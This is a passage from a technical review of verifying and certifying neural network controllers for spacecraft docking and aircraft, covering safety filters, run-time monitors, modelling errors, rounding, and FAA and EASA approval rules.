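For networks trained with the implicit monitor and no penalty for interventions, the success rate fell from 92% to 34% when the protection was off. Hamilton and colleagues conclude that dependence on the protection is always a risk, but that whether a given network develops it depends partly on the random seed. Penalizing interventions made dependence less likely. In three dimensions, networks trained with the implicit monitor and a penalty docked in 89% of flights with protection and 92% without.

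Docking success, shown in the third row, doesn't account for speeding on the way. With the protection off, these networks broke a speed limit on 155 of the 230 steps in an average flight. With it on, the monitor intervened on about 70% of steps. The networks had learned to fly too fast and brake at the end. With a penalty for interventions, speeding fell to about one step per flight but was not eliminated.

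Across all their experiments, Hamilton and colleagues got the most consistent results by penalising violations and using no protection in training. They recommend protection with a penalty when training must be safe, such as on real hardware. When they recorded the monitor's corrected command as if the network had chosen it, the networks trained with PPO and the explicit simplex monitor never docked in two dimensions.

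Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024), in *Safety Filtering While Training*, studied the size of the penalty a controller receives when a safety filter corrects its command. They trained quadrotor controllers in simulation to fly a figure of eight slightly too large for the permitted space. Their filter checks 20 steps ahead and makes the smallest change to the command that still leaves a safe path. The penalty grows with the size of the correction.

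With a penalty weight of 1, the controllers scored 214 out of a possible 250 with the filter and only 31 without it. With a weight of 10, they scored 211 either way. Judged by average score, the heavier penalty removed the controllers' dependence on the filter while lowering their score with it by only 3 points. The filter was still needed, because every controller broke the limits at some point when it flew without it. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with a Predictive Safety Filter for Motion Planning* (2025) reports that a filter on a drifting car made fewer corrections as training went on, but this doesn't show that the car would be safe without them.

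The best controller trained with the filter scored 2% more than the best one trained without it, when both flew with the filter. Controllers trained without the filter tend to push against the limits, and the filter's repeated corrections make their flight jerky. During training, the filter cut the share of steps that broke a limit from at least 67% to about 0.2%. Each simulated training step took about five times as long with the filter, but the controllers needed fewer steps to learn the task.

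On a real Crazyflie, a palm-sized quadrotor, the best controller trained with the filter scored 20% more than one trained with neither a filter nor a penalty. It scored only 1.4% more than one trained with a penalty for violations. Much of the benefit may therefore come from discouraging unsafe commands, whether or not a filter blocks them.

In theory, a safety filter need not reduce performance. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that a network can be trained with safety left to the filter and, in the limit of long training, perform as well as one trained with the safety constraints. In practice, a filter may be overcautious and block good commands that are safe. Run-time assurance improved performance in *Learning When to Act* (2026), where networks choose both a command and how long to hold it. Those trained with run-time assurance needed fewer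 control steps than those trained with only a stability reward.

### Checking a certificate along the flight path

A network's safety certificate can also be too large to verify before the flight. In *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically*, Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu (2025) verify it during the flight, and only for states the vehicle could reach soon. Their monitor computes a region that contains every state the vehicle could reach within a set time. It does this from the equations of motion and limits on the possible commands, without needing access to the controller.

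If this region contains no unsafe state, the flight continues. Otherwise the monitor finds the certificate's boundary between the vehicle and the unsafe states. Like Hyperlyve, it checks a ReLU certificate one linear piece at a time, but only along this boundary. If any piece fails the check, the monitor triggers a fail-safe response, such as switching to a backup controller.

Timing matters because the vehicle keeps moving during the check. Suppose the monitor receives a measurement every ε seconds and the fail-safe needs h seconds of warning. Each check must then look 2ε + h seconds ahead and finish within ε seconds. One ε covers the check itself, and the other covers the wait for the next result. If every check finishes on time, a positive result guarantees that the certificate holds along the flight path for at least the next h seconds.

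The team tested this on a satellite rendezvous with six state variables and a command every 0.1 seconds. Verifying a certificate with eight layers of 16 neurons in advance timed out after more than two hours. The flight monitor took less than 16 milliseconds per step on average, even when it looked 20 seconds ahead. But the guarantee depends on the slowest check, and checks can take longer near the certificate's boundary, where there are more pieces to examine.

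Looking further ahead also leads to more alarms. With this certificate, the monitor found a violation in 5 of 323 flights when it looked 4 seconds ahead, and in 164 when it looked 20 seconds ahead. An alarm means that the certificate fails somewhere the satellite could go, though the satellite may not go there. Aborting at every alarm would end about half the flights with the 20-second setting, while the 4-second setting might give too little warning for a slow manoeuvre.

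### Safety Nets

The Safety Net proposal of August 2026 relies on a trusted answer for every input. It compresses collision-avoidance tables into neural networks and stores the correct entry wherever a network gets one wrong. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* finds these errors by running the networks on every grid point in the tables, about 2 million for turn advisories and 36 million for climbs and descents. On average, the networks were right on 99.65% of the points for turns and 97.77% of those for climbs and descents.

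The combined systems take up 4.8 and 223 MiB, compared with at least 4 GiB for the full collision-avoidance table. Computing an advisory takes less than a tenth of a millisecond on a desktop processor, and the system needs only one per second. A worse network would make the stored table larger, but the output would still be correct at every grid point.

Real aircraft fly between the grid points, where the Safety Net and the original system can disagree because the Safety Net rounds each measurement to the nearest point and the original system interpolates. An earlier version from 2021 proved agreement over continuous boxes, but for a much smaller part of the problem. The new study also uses simplified tables. The table for turns assumes that both aircraft fly at 200 ft/s, and covering the full range of speeds and distances would take about 1.2 billion points for each network instead of 53,792.

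A Safety Net is useful when a table of good commands already exists but is too large to carry on board. The docking controller has no such table, so a Safety Net can't supply the right commands for it. Building one is impractical because the task has 13 variables and the grid would be far too large.

### What has to be trusted

| Approach | Guarantee | Cost | What has to be correct |
|---|---|---|---|
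| ReachECO | Safety from the chosen starts, for the proved horizon | A special type of controller and few state variables | Equations of motion, verifier, patched circuit |
| Run-time assurance | Safety from any state in the safe set | Interventions, which can delay or prevent arrival | Equations of motion, measurements, monitor, backup |
| In-flight certificate check | Warning before the certificate fails | False alarms | The same, plus every check finishing on time |
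| Safety Net | The reference table's answer at every grid point | Memory, and rounding between points | Reference table, lookup program |

For docking, repair gives the strongest result because it can also prove that the vehicle arrives. Run-time assurance suits larger networks, and it can respond to the vehicle's actual state, even if a gust or a fault has pushed it off the expected path. That advantage disappears if the vehicle has left the safe set or the monitor's prediction is wrong.

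The Crazyflie experiments show how hard it is to predict the drone's next state accurately. The filter assumes that the predicted and actual next states differ by no more than a set limit. The largest difference the team measured was 0.127, but there were many outliers, so they set the limit at 0.052, the average plus three standard deviations. They also let the filter violate its constraints at a penalty, because otherwise it sometimes had no solution. Both choices helped the drone fly, but they mean that the filter's mathematical guarantee doesn't fully apply to the drone.

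## From the verified model to the vehicle that flies

The safety filter on the Crazyflie lost part of its guarantee because the real drone sometimes moved differently from its model. The docking proofs depend on a model in the same way. They apply to a real deputy only if all of the following are true:

- Equations of motion: the deputy moves exactly as the Clohessy-Wiltshire equations predict.
- Time step: the controller issues a command once a second, on time, and nothing bad happens in between.
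- Measurements: the network receives the true position and velocity.
- Actuators: the thrusters deliver exactly the commanded force, without delay.
- Disturbances: no other force acts on the deputy.
- Starting region: the deputy is in a state that the proof covers when the controller takes over.
- Arithmetic: the flight computer gets the same output from the network as exact mathematics would.

The verified model's assumptions are slightly false on a real spacecraft. An engineer can often replace an exact value with a range, such as a mass between 11 and 12 kg, and prove the property for every value in the range. This gives the verifier more to search, and the controller needs enough margin to handle the worst case.

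### Errors in the equations of motion

The Clohessy-Wiltshire equations treat the change in gravity around the chief as linear. This hardly matters for docking, because the error at 150 m is around 10⁻⁸ m/s², millions of times smaller than the acceleration from a thruster. The deputy's changing mass is a bigger concern. If the deputy burns 1 kg of its 12 kg as fuel, full thrust accelerates it by 0.091 m/s² instead of 0.083, so every command has a 9% stronger effect than in the verified model.

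The verifier can cover this by treating the mass as an extra input that the network doesn't see. But the acceleration is the force divided by the mass, and both are now unknown, so the equations are no longer linear. Marabou would need linear bounds on that division, while alpha-beta-CROWN can bound it directly. *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems* allows a 5% thrust error, which has the same effect as a mass error of about 5%, but it doesn't prove that the vehicle docks.

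Training on varied models takes less computation than verification but proves nothing. Djebko, Baumann and colleagues (2025) describe in *LeLaR* a learned controller that turned a small satellite, InnoCube, in orbit. During training they varied the satellite's moments of inertia, which determine how hard it is to turn, by up to 15% per axis. This makes the controller less sensitive to errors in the model, but training can sample only a finite number of the possible values.

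### What happens between two commands

The docking certificate checks the deputy once per time step. In a one-second step, a thruster can change the velocity along its axis by up to 0.083 m/s, over 40% of the speed limit near the chief. The deputy might seem able to speed up and slow down again between checks without the proof covering it.

It can't if the thrust stays constant for the whole second, because the acceleration a is then nearly constant too. If the velocity is v₀ just after a command, the speed t seconds later satisfies

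speed² = |v₀|² + 2t(v₀ · a) + t²|a|²

The right side is an upward-opening parabola in t, so it is largest at the start or end of the one-second interval. Even a deputy that brakes and reverses, and so is slowest somewhere in the middle, reaches its highest speed at the start or end.

Two small corrections remain. The speed limit depends on the deputy's distance from the chief, and a deputy flying past the chief is closer to it midway between checks than at either one. Within 10 m of the chief, the deputy can come at most about 0.22 m closer between checks, which lowers the limit by less than 0.0005 m/s. The orbital terms also change the acceleration slightly during the second between checks, which adds about 0.00003 m/s. If the verifier proved a limit 0.001 m/s stricter at the checks, which is only 0.5% stricter close to the chief, the proof would cover every moment in between for a deputy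 within 100 m.

Obstacles are different because the deputy, at 0.2 m/s, moves 20 cm in the second between checks, so it could fly through a boom 5 cm thick without being inside it at any check. A proof that it is outside the boom at every check would therefore not rule out a collision. One remedy is to thicken the boom by 10 cm on every side in the proof. A deputy that touches the real boom is at most half a second from the nearest check, so it is within 10 cm of the boom at that check and inside the thickened one. The drawback is that the controller also has to avoid some space that is actually safe.

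Kresse and colleagues instead prove safety for every state between commands, so their repaired docking controllers don't need the argument about parabolas.

Issuing commands more often also shrinks the gaps, and it usually improves control. But it can ruin the proof. ArjomandBigdeli, Mata and Bak (2024), in *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time*, studied an aircraft that uses a camera to steer along a runway at 5 m/s. They divided its possible positions and headings into 16,384 cells and computed from which cells the aircraft is certain to stay on the runway:

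| Commands per second | Share of cells found safe |
|---|---|
| 1 | 90% |
| 2 | 89% |
| 10 | 76% |
| 100 | 0% |
| Continuous control | 84% |

At 100 commands per second, the analysis becomes less precise, but the aircraft doesn't become more dangerous. The analysis adds some error at every step, and it now takes 100 steps to cover one second. With a heading error of 10 degrees, the aircraft moves sideways by less than 1 cm per step, while a cell is about 16 cm wide. Rounding the result outwards to whole cells can therefore add far more distance than the aircraft actually moves.

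For continuous control, the team replaced the network in each cell with a linear formula plus an error margin, and used CORA to compute where the aircraft could go during each time step while the steering changed continuously. The safe share of 84% depends on those margins being wide enough. The team tried to check them with alpha-beta-CROWN and another verifier, but these returned no result for about 80% of the cells, even with some queries allowed 12 hours. Most of the checks that finished succeeded, but a few found errors about 5% beyond the margin. Widening the margins by 10% lowered the safe share only to 83%, but most of the checks still didn't finish. ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues point out that real controllers run neither continuously nor at a perfectly fixed rate, and leave irregular timing to future work.

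### Imperfect sensors and actuators

If the velocity reading can be off by 0.01 m/s, a vehicle whose controller targets exactly 0.2 m/s may fly at 0.21 m/s. A proof has to cover every true state paired with every reading the sensors could give for it. For docking, this adds four error variables to the four state variables, so halving every range would produce 256 parts instead of 16.

Thrusters can invalidate the argument about speed between commands. Many spacecraft thrusters are either fully on or off, and produce a smaller average force by firing for part of the step. Suppose the deputy moves at 0.12 m/s along x and 0.16 m/s along y, a speed of 0.2 m/s. The network commands 0.48 newtons forward along x and 0.48 newtons backward along y. One second later the two velocities have swapped, so the speed is unchanged. If both forces act steadily, the speed stays below 0.2 m/s in between. But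 if the x thruster fires at full force for 0.48 seconds before the y thruster starts, the deputy briefly moves at 0.16 m/s along both axes, and its speed of 0.226 m/s exceeds the limit near the chief.

Shortly before launch, the InnoCube team found that the speeds of the satellite's three reaction wheels were hard to measure and control accurately below 350 revolutions per minute. The satellite turns by speeding up or slowing down these wheels, so the team redesigned the controller to avoid long periods at those low speeds. Early tests in orbit showed that part of the network could do the job alone, and the safety requirements had changed, so the team trained that part further before using it. A proof completed before the team found the wheel problem would not have covered the wheels' actual behavior or the network's final weights.

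Sometimes the rules themselves leave no room for error. Teuber, Lohar and Beckert (2025), in *Of Good Demons and Bad Angels*, give the example of a robot at a distance p from a wall. Every T seconds it chooses a speed v towards the wall, and it may choose any v ≥ 0 for which p − Tv ≥ 0. With exact control the robot never hits the wall. But once it reaches the wall, the only permitted speed is zero, and the slightest forward error causes a collision. Stopping earlier doesn't solve the problem, because small errors can add up over many steps. The robot has to be able to back away. If the error in speed is at most δ, a safe rule is to allow any v, including negative values, for which

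p − T(v + δ) ≥ 0

The paper describes this as a game in which the good player, Demon, chooses the commands and the bad player, Angel, chooses the errors within a fixed bound. A set of rules is robust if Demon can keep the vehicle safe whatever errors Angel chooses. The verifier then has to show that the network's commands are a winning strategy, so its query includes the errors as extra inputs.

An existing set of rules for cruise control with continuous acceleration failed this test, so the team changed the rules before verifying the controller. The rules for aircraft that climb or descend to avoid a collision tolerated limited errors. It makes sense to run this test before training, since no network can be robust if every command the rules permit leaves it exposed to the next error.

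### Wind and other disturbances

A Lyapunov function can allow for a force that the controller doesn't know about. Let w be the disturbance during one step and ψ(w) a measure of its strength, which is never more than ν. Li and colleagues replace the usual requirement that V decreases with

V(next state) ≤ (1 − κ)V(s) + ψ(w)

where κ is a number between 0 and 1. The verifier has to prove this for every permitted disturbance and every state in a box with V(s) ≤ ρ, and also show that the next state stays in the box. V may now rise when the disturbance is strong.

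The vehicle still can't leave the set where V ≤ ρ if ν ≤ κρ, because from any state in that set, the next value of V is at most (1 − κ)ρ + ν, which is no more than ρ. Applying the inequality repeatedly shows that after t steps, V is at most (1 − κ)ᵗ times its starting value, plus ν/κ. The first term shrinks toward zero, so the vehicle ends up in or very near the set where V ≤ ν/κ instead of settling exactly at the target. A stronger disturbance makes this final set larger.

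For example, suppose a gust w can change the error by up to 0.1 in either direction at each step. For the altitude controller that halves the error at every step, the next error is then 0.5e + w. With V(e) = |e| and κ = 0.5, the error eventually settles to within 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. This bound can't be any smaller, because a steady gust of 0.1 holds the error at 0.2. The controller also still meets the earlier requirement that the next error stay within ±0.6, but with no margin, because the worst gust takes the error from e = 1 to exactly 0.6.

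Wei and colleagues say that requiring a decrease under every permitted disturbance makes both training and verification significantly more demanding. For docking, an unknown force along each axis adds two inputs, bringing the total to ten when the four measurement errors are included. Halving the range of every input would then give 1,024 parts.

The existing docking certificate would probably hold only under very small disturbances. It guarantees that V falls by at least 10⁻⁷ per step, so a disturbance that raises V by more than that could cancel the guaranteed decrease. The engineer also has to choose a bound on the disturbances the proof covers. A proof may not exist if the bound is too large, but a strong gust will exceed a bound that is too small, and the guarantee will then no longer apply.

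An operator can check whether V is at most β before engaging the docking controller, but this check uses the measured state, so measurement errors affect it too. If sensor errors could change V by up to 0.05, the operator should require a measured value of at most β − 0.05. If a fault later pushes the vehicle out of the proved region, the certificate no longer applies, and safety depends on a backup such as run-time assurance.

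### Replacing the camera with a generative model

A camera on the taxiing aircraft's wing takes a picture, a network estimates from the picture the aircraft's distance from the centre line and its heading error, and a simple formula turns these estimates into a steering angle. Proving anything about this system requires knowing which images the camera could produce in each state, and nobody has a formula for that.

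Katz and colleagues proposed a way around this in 2022, which ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues also use. The method trains a generative adversarial network (GAN), which produces realistic images, to draw what the camera would see. The GAN's inputs are the aircraft's position and heading, plus two numbers between −0.8 and 0.8 that represent other variation between images. Connecting the GAN to the controller gives a single network that maps the aircraft's state to a steering command, and verifiers can handle this combined network.

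The analysis used a much simpler version of the problem. The controller takes greyscale images of 8 by 16 pixels instead of the original 200 by 360 colour images, and a smaller network replaces the first GAN. With these changes and one command per second, the analysis showed that an aircraft starting within 10 m of the centre line and 10 degrees of the correct heading ends up in a small region around the centre after about 20 seconds.

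The two extra numbers have no direct physical meaning, so it is unclear which real conditions this covers. In *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) try to fix this with a different image generator, whose extra inputs are physical quantities, such as the lighting, each with a stated range. A proof then covers every combination of conditions in those ranges, even if the conditions change at every step, which is more demanding than most real weather.

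The new generators also produce more accurate images with fewer parameters. The table compares them on images that they didn't see in training, using a measure of structural similarity that equals 1 for identical images:

| Scene | Image generator | Parameters | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft taxiing | Original GAN | 2.76 million | 0.855 |
| Aircraft taxiing | Simplified GAN | 232,000 | 0.849 |
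| Aircraft taxiing | World model | 231,000 | 0.904 |
| Car braking, greyscale | GAN | 430,000 | 0.449 |
| Car braking, greyscale | World model | 30,000 | 0.713 |
| Car braking, colour | GAN | 3.86 million | 0.489 |
| Car braking, colour | World model | 29,000 | 0.823 |

Akinwande and colleagues ran their verification on the braking car, which must stop before an obstacle. They divided its starting distances and speeds into 10,000 cells. With the older greyscale GAN, a previous verifier had left 3,868 cells undecided. The new procedure decided all 10,000, proving 6,536 safe and finding a failure in each of the other 3,464. With the colour world model, it proved 4,677 cells safe, found failures in 3,498 and left 1,825 undecided, nearly all because it hadn't reached them.

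Most of the failures are unavoidable. The starting region includes cars travelling at up to 30 m/s at any distance up to 60 m, and the strongest possible braking is 7.93 m/s², so no controller could stop in time from about 32% of that region.

Proving the greyscale result took 1,043 hours on a high-end graphics processor, and Akinwande and colleagues estimate that the full colour result would take about 3,600. The perception network also affects how much can be proved in a given time. In tests limited to about 10 hours each, the procedure proved 120 cells with a simple convolutional network and only 10 with a much larger attention-based one, although the larger network estimated distance more accurately, with an average error of 0.17 m instead of 0.38 m.

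All these results depend on how well the generator represents the camera. Akinwande and colleagues trained and tested theirs on simulated images, and acknowledge that no formal guarantee connects the generator to a real camera. High average similarity between generated and real images can't provide one, because a single unusual shadow or patch of snow might cause a failure. Imperfect generated images would be enough, though, if the controller's command for every real image fell within the range the verifier had computed for that state. Engineers could test this on recorded flights, but only for the conditions in the recordings.

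### Rounding errors and faulty verifiers

Most network verifiers analyze networks in exact real arithmetic, but flight computers round. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, 16,777,216 + 1 − 16,777,216 equals 0 if the computer works from left to right, because it can't represent 16,777,217. Subtracting first gives 1. A network adds up long lists of numbers, so its output can depend on the order of the additions and the precision of the processor.

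Jia and Rinard showed in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) that rounding can make a verifier's answer wrong. They found inputs that contradicted the robustness claims of a complete verifier, and built networks that made an incomplete verifier give wrong results. More careful verifiers round all their bounds outwards, but this only guarantees that the bounds contain the output computed in exact arithmetic. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity proved in *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) that the output computed on the deployed hardware can still fall outside these bounds. They also built networks whose behaviour depends on the hardware and software that run them, and these networks misled every verifier they tested.

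An attacker built these networks deliberately. An ordinary controller that always performs its additions in the same order should differ from the exact network by only a tiny amount. Whether that difference matters depends on the margin in the proof. An error of one part in a million is harmless when a requirement has a margin of 1%, but it can invalidate a certificate that has to decrease by 10⁻⁷.

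One solution is to account for rounding in the proof, which Teuber and colleagues do by treating it as another of Angel's errors. Once the verifier has proved the controller safe for errors up to some bound, a tool called Daisy chooses how many bits to use for each number so that the total rounding error stays within that bound. Engineers can compile the resulting fixed-point program directly into hardware, and its guarantee holds for all future time. The docking controllers that Kresse and colleagues repaired avoid much of the problem because their Boolean circuits need no floating-point multiplication.

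A verifier can also contain bugs. To discourage wrong answers, the annual competition deducts 150 points for each one and awards 10 for each correct answer. The organisers can check a counterexample fairly easily by running the network on it, which they now do in one fixed software setup, according to Ladner and colleagues. A false proof is harder to catch, because the organisers normally discover it only if another tool finds a valid counterexample. ACT, one of the competing tools, tests for errors in its own analysis by running the network on sample inputs and checking that the results lie within its computed bounds.

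A stronger remedy is for the verifier to record its proof for a separate, much simpler program to check. For the altitude controller, the record would contain the two cases of the earlier proof, one for each sign of e. The checker only has to confirm that the cases cover everything and that the arithmetic in each is correct, which it can do with exact fractions. It doesn't have to find the cases or choose any bounds. Marabou can record such proofs for ReLU networks. Another approach is to prove the verifier's own code correct, as researchers have done for a robustness certifier cited in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026).

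Checked proofs can be very long, because they need a record of every part. The quadrotor proof would need 2.7 billion of these records. A checked proof about the exact network can also be wrong about the rounded version that runs on the flight computer, so an engineer needs both a trustworthy proof and a bound on the rounding.

### Learned controllers that have flown

Learned controllers have flown on several kinds of vehicle, but rarely on spacecraft. Of the 203 papers that Lu and colleagues reviewed, 189 relied mainly on simulation. Only three reported tests in orbit, and two of these described the same experiment.

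One of the two experiments was on InnoCube, a 4.2 kg satellite launched in January 2025. Its neural network ran once a second on a 40 MHz microcontroller and commanded the three reaction wheels. According to Lu and colleagues, the network brought the satellite to within 1 degree of the target on every axis in all seven repeated trials. The satellite's standard controller did so in three of seven, but Djebko and colleagues say its designers hadn't aimed for high performance.

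Seven successes in seven trials show, with 95% confidence, only that the success rate is above about 65%. The satellite also worked out its orientation from gyroscope readings alone, so a steady gyroscope error could have turned it away from the target without showing up in the results. To protect the satellite, the team limited each experiment to 15 minutes and used a monitor called the Safety Cage, which switched off the network if the readings left set limits.

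The other experiment used Astrobee, a free-flying robot inside the International Space Station. Its first attempt to return to its dock triggered a safe recovery. The second attempt succeeded, but an operator had to start it. An earlier project on the European satellite OPS-SAT tested the software connections in orbit, but the learned controller never steered the satellite.

Learned controllers have flown real aircraft. Akinwande and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which one raced drones at the level of human champions. The Crazyflie tests also used a real drone. In 2022 and 2023, the US Air Force and the research agency DARPA let learned controllers fly the X-62A, a modified F-16, including in mock dogfights against a crewed fighter. Safety pilots aboard the X-62A could take over.

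None of these flights is known to have used a controller trained with a verifier in the loop. The closest spacecraft example in the review by Lu and colleagues combined a compressed rendezvous network with formal verification, but the network ran on a workstation. The docking controllers with closed-loop proofs have run only in simulation.

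## What aviation and space authorities require

To put a controller on an airliner, a manufacturer has to convince the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in the United States or the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) in Europe that the whole aircraft remains safe. Both wrote their rules for software that people design from written requirements. A proof about a trained network can supply some of the evidence they require, but much of the rest has little to do with the network's mathematics.

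### How authorities approve flight software today

The process starts with a system safety assessment. Engineers list the ways each aircraft function could fail and grade each failure by its worst effect. As The Air Current explains, regulators accept the standard ARP4761 as a way to do this. For large passenger aircraft, the grade determines how rare the failure must be and how strictly the team has to develop the software:

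| Worst effect | Target per flight hour | Software level | Objectives in DO-178C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | 10⁻⁹ | A | 71 |
| Hazardous | 10⁻⁷ | B | 69 |
| Major | 10⁻⁵ | C | 62 |
| Minor | 10⁻³ | D | 26 |
| No safety effect | None | E | 0 |

Other aircraft can have milder requirements. The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* suggests that level D may be enough for a system that could make a small drone lose control.

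The probability targets apply to the whole function, including its sensors and computers. They don't translate into a failure rate for the software, because a programming error causes a failure whenever its trigger occurs. Testing couldn't confirm such a rate either, because showing a rate below 10⁻⁹ per hour with 95% confidence would take about 3 billion hours, or 340,000 years, without a failure. DO-178C, the standard for airborne software since 2011, therefore sets rules for how the team develops and checks the software.

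Under DO-178C, engineers break each system requirement into more detailed ones until a programmer can write code from them. Every piece of code has to trace back to a requirement. Testers write tests from the requirements, then measure which parts of the code the tests ran. If some code never ran, a test or a requirement may be missing, or the code may do something that isn't required.

Two companion documents matter for verified networks. DO-333, the formal methods supplement, lets a proof replace some reviews and tests. The applicant must show that the method is sound, justify every assumption, and still run tests on the flight computer. DO-330 covers tool qualification, the evidence that a software tool is reliable enough for an applicant to use its output without checking it. The strictest of its five levels applies to tools that could put an error into level A flight software. A tool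 that could miss an error but not introduce one falls under one of the two lowest levels.

Verification-in-the-loop training involves both types of tool. The training program produces the weights, so its errors could end up in the aircraft. The verifier's final run on the finished weights can only miss an error. An applicant would therefore do well to treat the training program, including the verifier inside it, as untrusted and base the safety claim on a separate final run of the verifier. EASA asks applicants to qualify the training environment to the extent that they rely on it. In *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer say the preferred approach is to rely on it as little as possible. If the verifier records a proof that a small independent program can check, the applicant might only need to qualify that program.

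Simulation and flight tests add further evidence. In *Verification & Validation (V&V) of Reinforcement Learning based Online Adaptive Flight Control*, Konatala, Müller and colleagues (2024) describe how they tested a controller that keeps learning in flight. They simulated the design, then the C code generated from it, and then ran that code in real time against a model of the aircraft. Before flying, they connected it to the actual aircraft, a Cessna Citation II, on the ground. They checked 11 of their 15 requirements, but not the four on wind and turbulence, the quality of the response, engine failure and handling. The flights were the first of their kind for this class of aircraft, but Konatala and colleagues note that the FAA had never certified an adaptive flight control system.

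### Why a trained network doesn't fit

In ordinary software, the docking speed limit would be a few lines of code that compute the distance, work out the limit and compare it with the speed, and a reviewer could point to those lines. The redesigned docking controller is a neural network with two hidden layers of 20 neurons each. If it has four inputs and two outputs, it has 562 weights and biases, none of which represents the speed limit.

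According to the FAA, traceability fails between the requirements and the network. Engineers can trace the flight code to a description of the network, since the code only has to carry out the right arithmetic. But they can't derive the weights from the requirements or explain how each weight helps meet them.

Code coverage also loses its value. The program that runs a network is mostly a loop of multiplications and additions, and every input passes through all the neurons. Bezzecchi and colleagues point out that a single test can therefore reach 100% coverage. Coverage would still be 100% if the weights were replaced with random numbers.

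A proof partly restores the link between a requirement and the network's weights by showing that the complete set of weights meets the requirement, without explaining any single weight. It doesn't cover the network's other behavior, so a controller proved to stay within a speed limit might still waste fuel or fire its thrusters in a pattern that wears them out.

### Rules for machine learning in December 2026

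EASA's main guidance is a concept paper, whose second issue came out in March 2024. It sorts systems by how much authority they have:

- Level 1: the system assists a person, who makes the decisions and carries them out.
- Level 2: the system can choose and carry out actions, but a person oversees it and can override it at any time.
- Level 3: the system has full authority, with a person monitoring it remotely or not involved at all.

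The second issue covers Levels 1 and 2. A neural flight controller with an attentive pilot could fall under Level 2, but a spacecraft that docks by itself would be Level 3 if the scheme applied to spacecraft.

The paper extends the usual V-shaped development process, in which engineers work down from requirements to code and back up through tests, into a W. In the first half of the W, the team collects data, trains the model and verifies it, and in the second half it converts the model into flight software and verifies it again on the target hardware. EASA calls the evidence from this process learning assurance. It is meant to show that the team has found and corrected errors in the learning process, and that the model performs well enough on inputs that weren't in its training data.

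The paper is guidance, although EASA can refer to it in individual projects. Formal rulemaking reached the consultation stage in November 2025, when EASA responded to the EU's AI Act by proposing detailed specifications for trustworthy AI (NPA 2025-07). According to AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence AI Consultation* (2025), the proposal prepares for requirements on AI assistance (Level 1) and human-AI teaming (Level 2). EASA planned a second proposal in 2026 to build the framework into the rules for each area of aviation, according to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open*. Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* places work on advanced automation in a phase that runs until 2027.

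Industry is writing a joint standard, called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave a target publication date of June 2026, after a first ballot drew about 1,800 comments. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still lists the standard as a draft, now due on 31 December 2026.

| Document | Status | Type of learning | Software levels | Autonomy |
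|---|---|---|---|---|
| EASA concept paper, Issue 02 | Guidance since March 2024 | Supervised, plus some unsupervised | C and below; D only for unsupervised | Levels 1 and 2 |
| ED-324 / ARP6983, first issue | Draft | Supervised, with no learning in flight | C and below | Crewed and uncrewed aircraft |
| FAA roadmap | Strategy since July 2024 | Fixed models first | Low-risk uses first | No set levels |

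None of these documents yet gives a docking controller trained by reinforcement learning a clear route to approval at the highest software levels. EASA has deferred reinforcement learning to a later update. The joint standard leaves it to a second issue, and EUROCAE expects a report on the gaps by 30 June 2027.

It's also unclear whether verification-in-the-loop training counts as supervised or reinforcement learning, because training on a verifier's counterexamples or bounds needs neither labelled examples nor rewards. An applicant might avoid this problem by training a second network to imitate the finished controller, which counts as supervised learning, and then verifying the copy from scratch, though an authority might not accept this.

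The FAA works project by project and uses existing rules wherever it can. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe an early case from Collins Aerospace, a small network that recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot. The function is level D because the pilot can ignore the advice. Collins documented the network, its operating conditions, its training data and its test results, and the FAA agreed on how this evidence could show compliance. In its roadmap, the FAA scheduled position papers for early 2026 on common uses, but set no date for a general advisory circular. It thought methods for highly critical systems might be possible within three to five years, or between 2027 and 2029.

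The authorities also differ on what counts as good evidence. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the FAA considers the joint standard too focused on the development process and wants more evaluation of the finished model. A proof may suit the FAA's approach better than the joint standard's, because it applies to the finished weights regardless of how the team produced them.

No authority certifies spacecraft designs as the FAA and EASA certify airliners. The FAA licenses commercial launches and re-entries, but the agency or company in charge of a mission usually sets the requirements for docking software. NASA's software rules, NPR 7150.2D, require complete coverage of safety-critical code under a demanding measure, but this measure has the same weakness for neural networks as it does in aviation. European missions commonly follow ECSS-E-ST-40C for software engineering and ECSS-Q-ST-80C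 for software quality. The organisation behind these standards added a machine learning handbook in 2024, but its advice is not binding.

### Which objectives a proof can support

EASA's objectives show most clearly where a proof would fit. The codes below are EASA's own:

| Objective | What a proof can contribute | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Verify the model against its requirements (LM-10) | Covers every state in a region | Requirements the verifier can't express |
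| Show stability under small input changes (LM-12) | Limits the effect of sensor noise | Whether the assumed noise is realistic |
| Show robustness in adverse conditions (LM-13) | Finds harmful inputs or rules them out | Conditions missing from the model |
| Bound performance on unseen data (LM-04) | Covers unseen states for the proved property | Average performance |
| Preserve properties in the flight version (IMP-06) | Limits the effect of rounding or compression | Timing, memory and hardware faults |
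| Check that the requirements are right (DA-07) | Counterexamples can expose a poor requirement | Expert judgement |

Of EASA's objectives, requirements-based verification is the best match for verification-in-the-loop training. EASA recommends testing for this objective and wants performance tests of the model to cover every pair of operating parameters, whereas a successful proof covers all combinations of all parameters. For robustness, EASA calls formal methods promising but says they seem limited to local checks at present. It also suggests using them to find adversarial inputs and retraining on them, which is a simple form of counterexample-guided training.

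The objective on unseen data shows how much a proof can add. One classical bound on the gap between performance in training and in operation is

√[(d · ln(2N/d) + ln(1/δ)) / N]

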